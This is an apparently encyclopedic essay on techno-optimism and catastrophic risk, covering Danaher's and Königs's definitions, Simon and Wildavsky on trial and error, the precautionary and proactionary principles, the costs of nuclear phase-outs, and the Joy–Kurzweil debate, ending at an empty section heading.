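# Techno-optimism and catastrophic risk: the arguments, the safeguards and the critics

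## What techno-optimism claims and what counts as a safeguard

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. It is common in industry and politics but much rarer in universities, where a lot of the writing on technology focuses on its harms. In September 2019, for example, a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, whether technology could get humanity out of climate change, and he replied that "you can invent your way out of any box".

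Techno-optimism is harder to defend when the technology is itself the danger. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI could all cause enormous harm, so techno-optimists have to explain why more invention should make people safer. Many reply that wealth and know-how are the best protection available, and that caution mostly delays both. Some critics answer that optimism without specific safeguards is a cover for commercial interests. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "optimism" and "safeguard".

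### Danaher's analysis

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher in Galway, tried to give techno-optimism the structure he thought it lacked. He started from the philosopher Paul Prescott's account of pessimism as a stance, meaning a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person actively keeps up over time. The pessimist is committed to the view that the bad prevails over the good. Danaher reversed this to define an optimist as someone who holds that the good does or will prevail over the bad. A techno-optimist also holds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. "Technology" here means everything a society invents and builds, so having high hopes for one vaccine does not make someone a techno-optimist in Danaher's sense.

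Techno-optimists differ over how far the good outweighs the bad, whether it does so already or only will in the future, how certain this is, and how much of it is due to technology. A strong techno-optimist thinks that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks only that the good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as an important but not decisive help. People can combine strong and weak views on these questions. Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their biological limits, are often pessimistic about the present but very optimistic about the future.

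Whatever the mixture, Danaher thinks an optimist must defend four premises. He took the first three from a 1966 paper on optimism by the philosopher Margaret Boden and added the fourth himself. Nuclear weapons show what each one involves:

- The facts premise states how things stand or will stand. An optimist about the bomb might point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war with each other during the Cold War, and would also need some estimate of the chance of a nuclear war in the future.
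- The values premise states what counts as good or bad. Do only the people now alive count, or also the generations that a nuclear war would prevent from being born?
- The evaluation premise puts facts and values together. Here the optimist has to maintain that decades without a war between the great powers outweigh the standing chance of a far worse one.
- The technology premise gives technology a key role in the good result. If the peace came mainly from diplomacy, trade or luck, the bomb earns no credit for it.

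Danaher mentions the deterrence argument in a footnote and thinks it would be a stretch to call the bomb good all things considered. The scheme is useful for finding where two people disagree. They may agree on every fact about nuclear arsenals and still reach opposite conclusions because only one of them counts people not yet born.

Danaher then goes through five critiques:

- The values critique is that optimists measure progress by contestable standards, such as income and consumer choice.
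- According to the treadmill critique, people get used to each improvement and soon feel no better off than before.
- The unsustainability critique is that growth uses up finite resources, and that in the very long run entropy, the drift of the universe towards disorder, will undo every gain.
- The insufficiency critique is that technology alone cannot secure a good outcome, because people have to invent it and can turn it to good or ill.
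- The irrationality critique is that nobody can predict future technology well enough to justify confidence in it, so that optimism about the future resembles religious faith.

He replies to all five critiques but concedes much to the last two, which matter most for catastrophes. He agrees with the insufficiency critique that good outcomes depend on institutions that produce ideas, choose among them and turn them into things. None of the institutions that now do the choosing selects directly for the good prevailing over the bad. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what the majority prefers, scientific bodies what survives testing and review, and regulators what complies with the rules. He calls the irrationality critique "unassailable" in one sense, because forecasts of technology beyond a few years are dubious. He cites Michael Keary's work on climate models, whose builders often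 assumed smooth technical progress although past progress was uneven and partly due to luck.

Strong techno-optimism is incompatible with those concessions because it requires both certainty and a technology that is sufficient by itself. Danaher adds that confident pessimism about the future is also untenable, because it requires the same missing knowledge.

Danaher defends a more modest view that depends on human action. He thinks it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. In his view, believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to do what success requires, so they should hold the belief and act on it. The step from belief to success is the weakest part of the argument. Danaher supports it with psychological studies of individuals, including patients with HIV or breast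 cancer, in which people with positive beliefs about their own capacities tended to do better. Applying these findings to humanity as a whole is a large extrapolation. A patient who expects to recover may take better care of herself, but a company that expects its product to be harmless may take less care. Danaher does guard against complacency by following the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti in requiring optimists to act, not just believe that all will be well.

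### Is it enough that things improve?

Peter Königs (2022), in *What is Techno-Optimism?*, found much of this framework compelling but criticized its definition of techno-optimism. He argued that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether good outweighs bad overall. To decide whether to welcome or restrain new technology, people need to know whether it will make things better or worse. Danaher had considered and rejected this view. If everyone in a wretched world got one extra ice cream a week, the world would improve, but he saw no ground for optimism in that.

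Nobody knows in advance what a technology will do, so Königs refined the claim that "things improve" to cover the whole spread of possible outcomes, with the probability and value of each. In this version, an optimist about a technology thinks that the spread is favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo.

Königs's best example is a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and about a 20% chance of wiping out humankind. He classes a person who holds these beliefs as a pessimist. He wrote that if someone said we can be optimistic about AI because "there is only a 20% chance of it destroying civilization", we would take it for a cynical joke. Danaher's scheme handles the case less well. His moderate techno-optimist needs to think it "more probable than not" that the good will prevail, and a person who expects a splendid world with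 80% probability meets that condition, even if the other 20% is extinction.

An optimist can be right that a technology will very probably do good but wrong that we should want it, because even a small chance of disaster can outweigh the likely gain if the disaster is bad enough. Suppose that a technology brings a gain *G* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, and that disaster has probability *p*. By expected value, which is only one way to judge a gamble, the technology is worth having if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. At a 20% risk, the gain must exceed a quarter of the loss. At 1%, it need only exceed a ninety-ninth of the loss, but even that is hard if *L* is the death of everyone, and harder still if *L* includes everyone who would have lived later.

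Königs's comparison of the new technology with the status quo can also favour the optimist, because the status quo has its own dangers and the technology might remove some of them. He leaves open how small the risk of extinction from a superintelligent AI would have to be before we should welcome one. His account still seems the more useful of the two for catastrophic risk, because an optimist who adopts it has to weigh the worst outcomes.

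### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of severe harm to a large part of humanity or to civilisation. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and extinction is the clearest example. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild and learn from it, which humanity could not do after an existential catastrophe.

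The review *Extinction of the human species* finds no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk, and notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. In December 2022 the US Congress added definitions of "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" to Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The law defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore not meet the legal definition of an existential risk, though it would fit the broader definition of a global catastrophic risk. The law's examples of catastrophic and existential threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and the deliberate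 or accidental misuse of emerging technologies.

Philosophers find existential catastrophe hard to define, even in simple cases. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as the end of intelligent and sentient life on Earth. This definition fails if people have already settled comfortably on other planets, because where they live has no moral importance in itself. For most disputes about technology, these refinements matter less than whether a disaster allows recovery.

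### Five questions for a safeguard

A safeguard is a measure that makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. It may be a device, a law or an institution. Nearly everyone in these debates favours safety, so this reference uses five questions to tell a specified safeguard from a good intention. What hazard does it address? What is the measure? Who must carry it out? When does it apply? How can anyone check that it works? These questions were devised for this reference and are not an established standard.

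The compressed-air tank in a car repair shop is a good test case. A pump fills the tank, and if the pump fails to switch off, the pressure rises until the tank bursts. US workplace regulations, published online in the eCFR, address this in a few lines.

The hazard is a tank that bursts from too much pressure. The measure is one or more spring-loaded safety valves, with enough combined capacity to keep the pressure from rising more than 10% above the tank's permitted maximum. For a tank with a limit of 150 pounds per square inch, that means 165 at most. The valve rules do not name a responsible person, but the regulations bind employers, so the duty falls on the owner of the shop. The trigger is mechanical. The valve opens when the air pushes harder than the spring, so nobody has to notice the problem or make a decision. The tank must have a pressure gauge in plain view, and the employer must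 test the valves "frequently and at regular intervals".

Two further clauses protect the safeguard itself. Nobody may put another valve between the tank and its safety valve, and the safety valve must sit where people or weather cannot readily disable it. The drafters had apparently considered that a worker might disable the valve because he was tired of the hissing. The answer on testing is the weakest, because "frequently" does not specify an interval and two inspectors could disagree about what it means.

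Suppose the shop owner had said only that he takes pressure seriously, or that stronger steel is on its way. Both statements might be true, but they answer none of the five questions, and a customer standing next to the tank couldn't act on them. A safeguard may still be bad even if all five questions have answers. The valve may be too small, for example. But with those answers, an outsider can find the problem and point it out.

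By this measure, Danaher's modest optimism is only partly specified. He wants people to build institutions that choose good technologies over bad ones, and he insists that they must act. But he assigns this work to humanity "as a collective" and names no particular hazard, trigger or check. These omissions are a minor fault in a philosophical essay, but a bigger one in a programme for governing a dangerous technology.

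### Who is who

The present debate is mostly about AI, and its best-known optimists are investors and accelerationists. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) presents it as a challenge to prevailing pessimism about technology. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in late 2022, want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. The movement's leading voice is Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes his estimate that an existential catastrophe from human-level AI has a "zero or near zero probability".

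Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that fewer people called themselves e/acc by the end of 2025 than at the movement's peak in 2024, and that much of its spirit had passed to a "Tech Right" around Andreessen and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Justen has a disclosed stake in the subject because the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Justen's employer, receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.

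Defensive accelerationists (d/acc for short) follow Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He proposed selectively speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation.

The heads of the large AI companies are a different kind of optimist. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all endorsed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three continued building AI. Anthropic's defenders argue, in Justen's account, that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research, press its rivals into matching its commitments and warn governments in time. Its harsher critics consider the company hypocritical.

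Critics of techno-optimism have little in common. Some fear AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for shutting down AI development, was an ardent techno-optimist in the late 1990s and wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. Ethics and bias researchers such as Timnit Gebru object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated systems, criticise both extreme optimists and extreme pessimists.

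Others criticize Andreessen and his allies in particular. Bhalla and Robinson (2023), in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, argue that this kind of optimism "simply justifies elite power". In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he admires the manifesto's hopefulness but complains that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees. David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, distinguishes a hopeful temperament from what he calls the techno-optimist political project in *A reply to Noah Smith*. In that project, Silicon Valley builds a profitable future free of regulation and taxes. He points out that a person can have the temperament and still want real penalties for a self-driving car company that lies to regulators about its accidents.

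## Trial and error against precaution, 1981 to 2004

Two American academics made most of the techno-optimist case against precaution in the 1980s, long before the present debate about AI. The economist Julian Simon argued that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by taking risks and learning from the results. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Simon among its "patron saints" and borrows his phrase for people, "the ultimate resource". It does not list Wildavsky, although its attack on precaution is closer to his work than to Simon's.

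### Simon on scarcity

Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* was first published in 1981, after a decade of oil shocks and famine forecasts. He summed up its argument in the conclusion he drafted in 1993 for the second edition. Suppose that population and incomes grow, so people want more copper. The price rises, which gives inventors and entrepreneurs a reason to look for new ore, better ways of extracting it or a substitute. Many fail, "at cost to themselves", but a few succeed, and because their discoveries outlast the shortage, copper ends up cheaper than it was before.

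Two ideas support this account. The first is that price is the right measure of scarcity, because people want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity, and something else may do the same job. The second is that knowledge benefits people other than those who discover it, so more people means more problems at first but also more people to solve them. Simon thought this worked best where people were free to trade and keep what they earned, and he cited the contrasts between North and South Korea and between East and West Germany.

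In 1980 Simon backed his forecasts by betting the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid. Simon was also lucky with the dates. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

Simon said little about catastrophe. In the introduction to the second edition, *What are the Real Population and Resource Problems?*, he noted that a larger species is normally better protected against being wiped out. He saw no signs of an approaching crash, but conceded in the conclusion that "war or some new pollution may do us all in".

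The concession matters because Simon's mechanism depends on two conditions that a catastrophe may not meet. The first is a warning, which rising prices provide. Copper becomes more expensive long before it runs out, but there is no comparable warning before an engineered virus escapes. The second is that failures harm mainly those who fail. A prospector who finds no ore loses his own money, but a laboratory that loses control of a virus may kill people who have no connection to it. Simon wrote that each backward step leads to about "1.0001 steps forward", but this recovery is possible only if some people survive the backward step.

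### Wildavsky on safety

Wildavsky, who taught at Berkeley, made a similar case about danger. In *Richer is Safer* (1980) he observed that wealth and safety had grown together for a century, and asked why American policy now treated them as opposed. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he had written *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* in which he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

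His main statement of the theory is *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means efforts to "predict and prevent potential dangers before damage is done", a definition that the essay *Carrying the Fire* takes from the book. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". For example, a rule that keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can respond quickly to an unforeseen disease is a source of resilience.

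In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. The safety valve on a compressed-air tank meets these conditions, because engineers know exactly how tanks burst. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs a stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations, that people can use on almost any problem.

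Wildavsky built the case for resilience on three principles, which the sociologist James Short set out in a review essay. As Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports them, they are:

- The principle of uncertainty: nobody can ever be certain what a new thing will do.
- The axiom of connectedness: the same objects and actions bring both safety and harm. A vaccine that protects millions may injure a few, so banning whatever does harm also removes protection.
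- The rule of sacrifice: a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. If the government rescues every failing firm, for example, the economy as a whole loses its ability to adapt.

Wildavsky concluded from these that people have to discover safety by trial and error. They try something on a small scale, find out what goes wrong and correct it. Many separate people should do this at once, so that everyone can learn from each person's mistakes. He opposed "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Social Thought Radio's *Aaron Wildavsky* explains that he saw this policy as circular, because it demands proof of safety before the tests that could supply the proof. He wanted regulators to look for net benefit, counting the good that a ban prevents as well as the harm.

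Wildavsky found support in biology. The body fights unforeseen infections. The ecologist C. S. Holling had observed that populations in harsh, changeable climates coped better with extremes than populations in stable ones. Wildavsky concluded that a society that suppresses every small disturbance may lose the ability to deal with a large one.

According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. This rule makes good sense for ordinary hazards, but it depends on how much people know and not on how bad the harm could be. It therefore favors resilience for a danger that is poorly understood and could kill everyone, even though resilience is least able to help in that case.

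### Are richer societies safer?

Resilience depends on resources, so Wildavsky needed to show that wealth makes people safer. The broad evidence for this is strong. According to the Econlib article, 140 of every 1,000 American babies died in infancy in 1900, compared with 7 in 2002. Deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88% over roughly the same period. The Wildavskys also cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income makes a 45-year-old factory worker about as much safer as removing every hazard from his workplace would.

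The pattern holds within countries as well. The summary of a 1981 version of *Richer is Safer* reports that in the United Kingdom people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. Some of that gap probably exists because illness stops people from earning.

Disasters offer a more direct test. Wildavsky compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed about 65 people, with the slightly weaker one that struck Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. He put the death toll in Managua in the tens of thousands. Most estimates are lower, from about 4,000 to 11,000, but still far above the toll in Los Angeles. Better buildings and hospitals probably explain much of the difference. But building codes are themselves a form of anticipation, so the comparison shows the value of wealth more clearly than the value of resilience over prevention.

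If wealth protects people, then an expensive safety rule can kill by making them poorer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* draws from Wildavsky's work the minimum test that a regulation must save more people than it kills. The institute, a free-market think tank, holds that many of America's costlier rules fail it. The test is reasonable, but applying it requires a good estimate of how many deaths a given loss of income causes, which is much harder to establish than the general link between wealth and health.

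Martin Katzman admired *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his review, he accepted that wealth brings safety on average but doubted that a little more wealth always brings a little more safety. Relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than richer Nevada, apparently because of how people lived. He also thought that good risk management needs both strategies, just as insurers try to prevent fires and also cover the losses.

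Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky attacked American tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Wildavsky complained that courts had begun to hold firms liable even when they were not at fault, so the threat of a lawsuit worked like a regulation and kept useful products off the market. Katzman replied that compensation spreads the cost of accidents and may make people readier to accept new technology. On this point, Katzman seems to have applied Wildavsky's theory more consistently than Wildavsky did.

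Short's objections are more fundamental. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who gets which, yet people are unlikely to accept a risk because it benefits somebody else. People can learn from trial and error only if someone records the errors and reports them. Short doubted that companies can be relied on to run honest trials when the truth would cost them money, and many hazards came to light only because governments monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky's preferences would seem to allow.

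Wildavsky also thought that people disagree over risk because they choose what to fear in order to defend their way of life. In his account, egalitarians fear technology because they see it as a tool of big business, while competitive individualists see risk as opportunity. Opponents of regulation have often used this theory to explain away public fears, but it applies equally to them. An investor's confidence in a new technology may reflect a way of life as much as a protester's alarm does, so the theory does not show which of them has judged the danger correctly.

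### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle, which Wildavsky opposed, became international doctrine soon after his book appeared. The principle has more than one version, and most of the disagreement about it depends on which version people have in mind.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", for which "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This was the first global statement of the idea, according to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*. The principle bans no technology, and governments can still reject a measure that costs too much.

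The standard strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin, held from 23 to 25 January 1998 according to IATP's copy of the statement. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

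| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Response | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Who must act | States, according to their capabilities | Corporations, governments, communities, scientists and other individuals |

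San Francisco's 2003 law, which the Econlib article quotes, follows the Rio Declaration closely but leaves out the condition that measures be cost-effective. The Wildavskys object that such rules assume regulation will do more for health than its absence, which their supporters ought to prove. Matt Ridley, a British science writer, similarly complains in *How Innovation Works* that the European Union's version holds new technology to a higher standard than old, because it counts the hazards of an innovation but ignores the existing harms that the innovation might replace. A participant in a Progress Forum discussion of the manifesto quotes the passage.

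The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took this objection further in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong principle is too demanding to guide anyone, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids nuclear plants because they might have accidents, and coal plants because they pollute the air and warm the climate. It also forbids doing without the power, because that would leave people cold and poor, which threatens their health. Sunstein suggested that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice the dangers that come to mind easily, such as a nuclear accident, and overlook others, such as early deaths from coal smoke.

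Defenders can partly answer this by citing the Wingspread statement, which calls for "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". A regulator who took that clause seriously would have to compare nuclear power with coal. But once she compares the dangers on each side, her decision depends mainly on that comparison and much less on who bears the burden of proof.

Sunstein still saw a use for precaution, and he proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. When a catastrophe is possible and people cannot put probabilities on the outcomes, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He added that the precaution must not cost so much that it creates a comparable disaster, and that governments should look for the cheapest way to take it. Where probabilities are available, he wanted governments to weigh costs against benefits and perhaps pay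 extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance.

This is a much better rule than either Wingspread's or a blanket rejection of precaution. People can still disagree about what counts as a real possibility of catastrophe, since almost anyone can imagine a given technology, or its absence, ending in disaster.

### Did opponents of nuclear power invent the principle?

Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...", which he considers perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He cites no evidence for this account of its origin, and the history does not support it.

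The principle comes from West Germany, where it was called *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen's *The Precautionary Principle in Germany* (1994) traces its development from clean air policy at the start of the 1970s. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974 required industrial plants to limit their emissions as far as the state of technology allowed, without waiting for proof that a given chimney had harmed anyone. In the early 1980s, when Germans feared that acid rain was killing their forests, the government used the same reasoning to make large power stations cut their sulphur emissions. Most of those stations burned coal, so the rules made coal power, the main rival of nuclear power, more expensive.

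German nuclear law used the word *Vorsorge* even earlier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allowed the authorities to license a reactor only if the operator had taken the necessary precautions against damage. But the act's first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act's licensing rules in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and ruled that citizens must accept the small risk that remains after operators have taken those precautions. German utilities kept connecting new reactors to the grid until 1989.

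The dates do not fit in the United States or France either. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, 14 years before the Rio Declaration. Slower growth in demand, rising construction costs and stricter safety rules had made reactors unattractive. France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, when it got more than three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants.

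Andreessen's claim about the origin is therefore wrong. He has a stronger case if he means that precautionary attitudes later helped close reactors, and that closing them was a costly mistake. Two groups of economists have measured part of that cost.

### What caution about nuclear power cost

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Over the next 14 months Japan shut down all its other reactors, and utilities replaced most of the lost power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions.

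Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used this price rise to study mortality in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had depended more on nuclear power than others. The economists found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold about 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be around 4,600.

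For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation, so even the accident's toll came mostly from the evacuation. The estimate for the shutdown covers only deaths from higher prices and omits any from the smoke of burning more fossil fuel.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha focused mainly on air pollution in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. After Fukushima, the German government closed eight reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data on German power plants to train a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They compared the predictions with what happened and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

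Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of it came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from breathing polluted air. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part. They found that the benefits of closing the plants, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, were much smaller than the cost.

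Both results depend on models of what would have happened otherwise, and the German figure also depends on the value placed on a life. Closing reactors did not make the Japanese deaths inevitable, because the government could have subsidised heating. Still, the two studies use different data and examine different ways that closing reactors can cause deaths, and both indicate that the caution probably killed more people than it saved. This is good evidence for Wildavsky's claim that refusing a risk can be dangerous, and for Sunstein's claim that the strong principle hides some of the dangers.

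The nuclear case is weaker evidence about catastrophes that nobody has yet seen. By 2011 engineers had decades of experience with reactors, including three serious accidents, none of which had threatened civilisation. Economists could roughly estimate the cost of another accident, but they have no such record for an engineered pandemic or a machine more capable than its makers.

### When the first error is the last

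Trial and error works only if a society survives its mistakes and can learn from them. That is possible after a bridge collapse or even a reactor meltdown, but not after an accident that destroys the society itself.

Suppose that a society tries 1,000 new technologies, and that each has a 0.1% chance of a failure from which there is no recovery. Every trial looks like a good bet, because the chance of surviving it is 99.9%. If the trials are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

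0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the society has about a 37% chance of surviving. In general, the chance of surviving *n* trials that each carry a small risk *p* is about e^(−*np*), so it depends only on the product of *n* and *p*. The society's chance would be about 90% if each trial carried a 0.01% risk, and about one in 23,000 if each carried a 1% risk.

These numbers are illustrative. Few inventions carry any risk of ending civilisation, and nobody knows how large the risk is for those that might. The risk also need not stay constant. If people learn from near misses and smaller accidents, and this halves the risk after every hundred trials, the chance of surviving all 1,000 rises from 37% to about 82%. This is the best reply open to someone who shares Wildavsky's view, but it works only if the technology produces smaller accidents before the fatal one, and people notice them and act.

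The calculation also undermines one of Wildavsky's inferences. In a passage that Short quotes, Wildavsky noted that society keeps getting safer even though new dangers keep appearing, and inferred that new things must on balance add more to safety than they take away. But the 37% of societies that survived all 1,000 trials could draw the same inference, because they would have long records of rising safety and no unrecoverable failure, even though the odds were against them from the start.

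Wildavsky knew that some errors are not survivable. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that a sufficiently fragile society would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But he worried that the disasters people can imagine are "potentially limitless", and that a society trying to prevent them all would have no resources left for the dangers that arose.

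That is a fair objection to trying to prevent every imaginable disaster, but it gives no reason to treat the plausible ones like ordinary risks. Wildavsky advised sampling the unknown "in small doses", which is sensible if the technology can be tried that way. A company can give a new drug to 20 volunteers before it gives it to 20 million people, but something that copies itself may not allow such a small trial.

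### Joy, Kurzweil and More

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was frightened by self-replication. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines out of molecules) and robotics. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large, visible industry, and it explodes only once. Joy feared that small groups could use the new technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products could multiply on their own.

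Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up developing the technologies that were too dangerous and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international convention banned in 1972. He wanted a similar agreement, verified by inspections, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

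The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, so the episode supports Joy's demand for verification. It also shows how hard his plan would have been to carry out, especially because research that needs only a small laboratory is harder to monitor than missiles.

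Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts about intelligent machines had helped to alarm Joy, replied in essays and then at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought broad relinquishment was impossible, because these technologies come from thousands of small, useful advances in medicine, computing and materials. Stopping them all, he argued, would require a worldwide police state and deprive sick people of cures. It would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, and leave responsible people with no defences ready.

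Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous capabilities while keeping the rest of the field. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted much more spending on defensive technologies. He was encouraged that antivirus software had kept computer viruses, which also copy themselves, to the level of a nuisance.

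The analogy with computer viruses is the argument's weak point, because defenders learned to stop those viruses by watching thousands of attacks, few of which killed anyone. Kurzweil answered that people release computer viruses freely because the stakes are low, and that society would respond far more seriously to a deadly threat. That may be true after a first attack, but society must either be able to survive that attack or already have a defence, which requires someone to have anticipated it.

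In practice the two men's views were not so far apart. In a joint article for *The New York Times* in October 2005, they condemned the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they called a recipe for a weapon. They asked for international agreements to limit the spread of such information and for a huge programme to develop defences against new viruses. A leading techno-optimist had accepted a restriction aimed at a specific hazard, and nobody could reasonably have called him an enemy of technology for it.

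The philosopher Max More tried to turn the optimists' position into a general rule. More had founded the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, and in 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as a direct replacement for the precautionary one. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. An innovator who follows More's rule, or a regulator who judges the innovation, must:

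- use an objective and explicit procedure, with forecasts that rest on science and with outside experts to check for bias;
- consider all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and count the benefits lost by giving up the technology;
- keep the process open to everyone whom the decision may affect;
- use methods no more complicated than the problem requires;
- deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones;
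- judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones;
- restrict an activity only if its harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and then only in proportion;
- fix a time to review the decision.

Much of this is good practice, and it corrects the fault Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle by making people count the risks on every side. But most of its requirements restrain regulators. It requires very little of innovators, who are not obliged to test their products, insure against damage or stop if a test goes badly. As a safeguard, it leaves others to decide which hazard to address, what measure to take and who is responsible.

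Its priorities also conflict in the worst cases. More ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, which would favour caution about anything that might end civilisation. But he also ranks certain threats above uncertain ones and immediate threats above distant ones. A catastrophe that has never happened is irreversible, but it is also uncertain and often distant, and a 0.1% chance of one would hardly count as reasonably probable. Someone who applied More's test separately to each of the 1,000 trials could approve every one.

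## Whether solved problems predict solved catastrophes, 2011 to 2019

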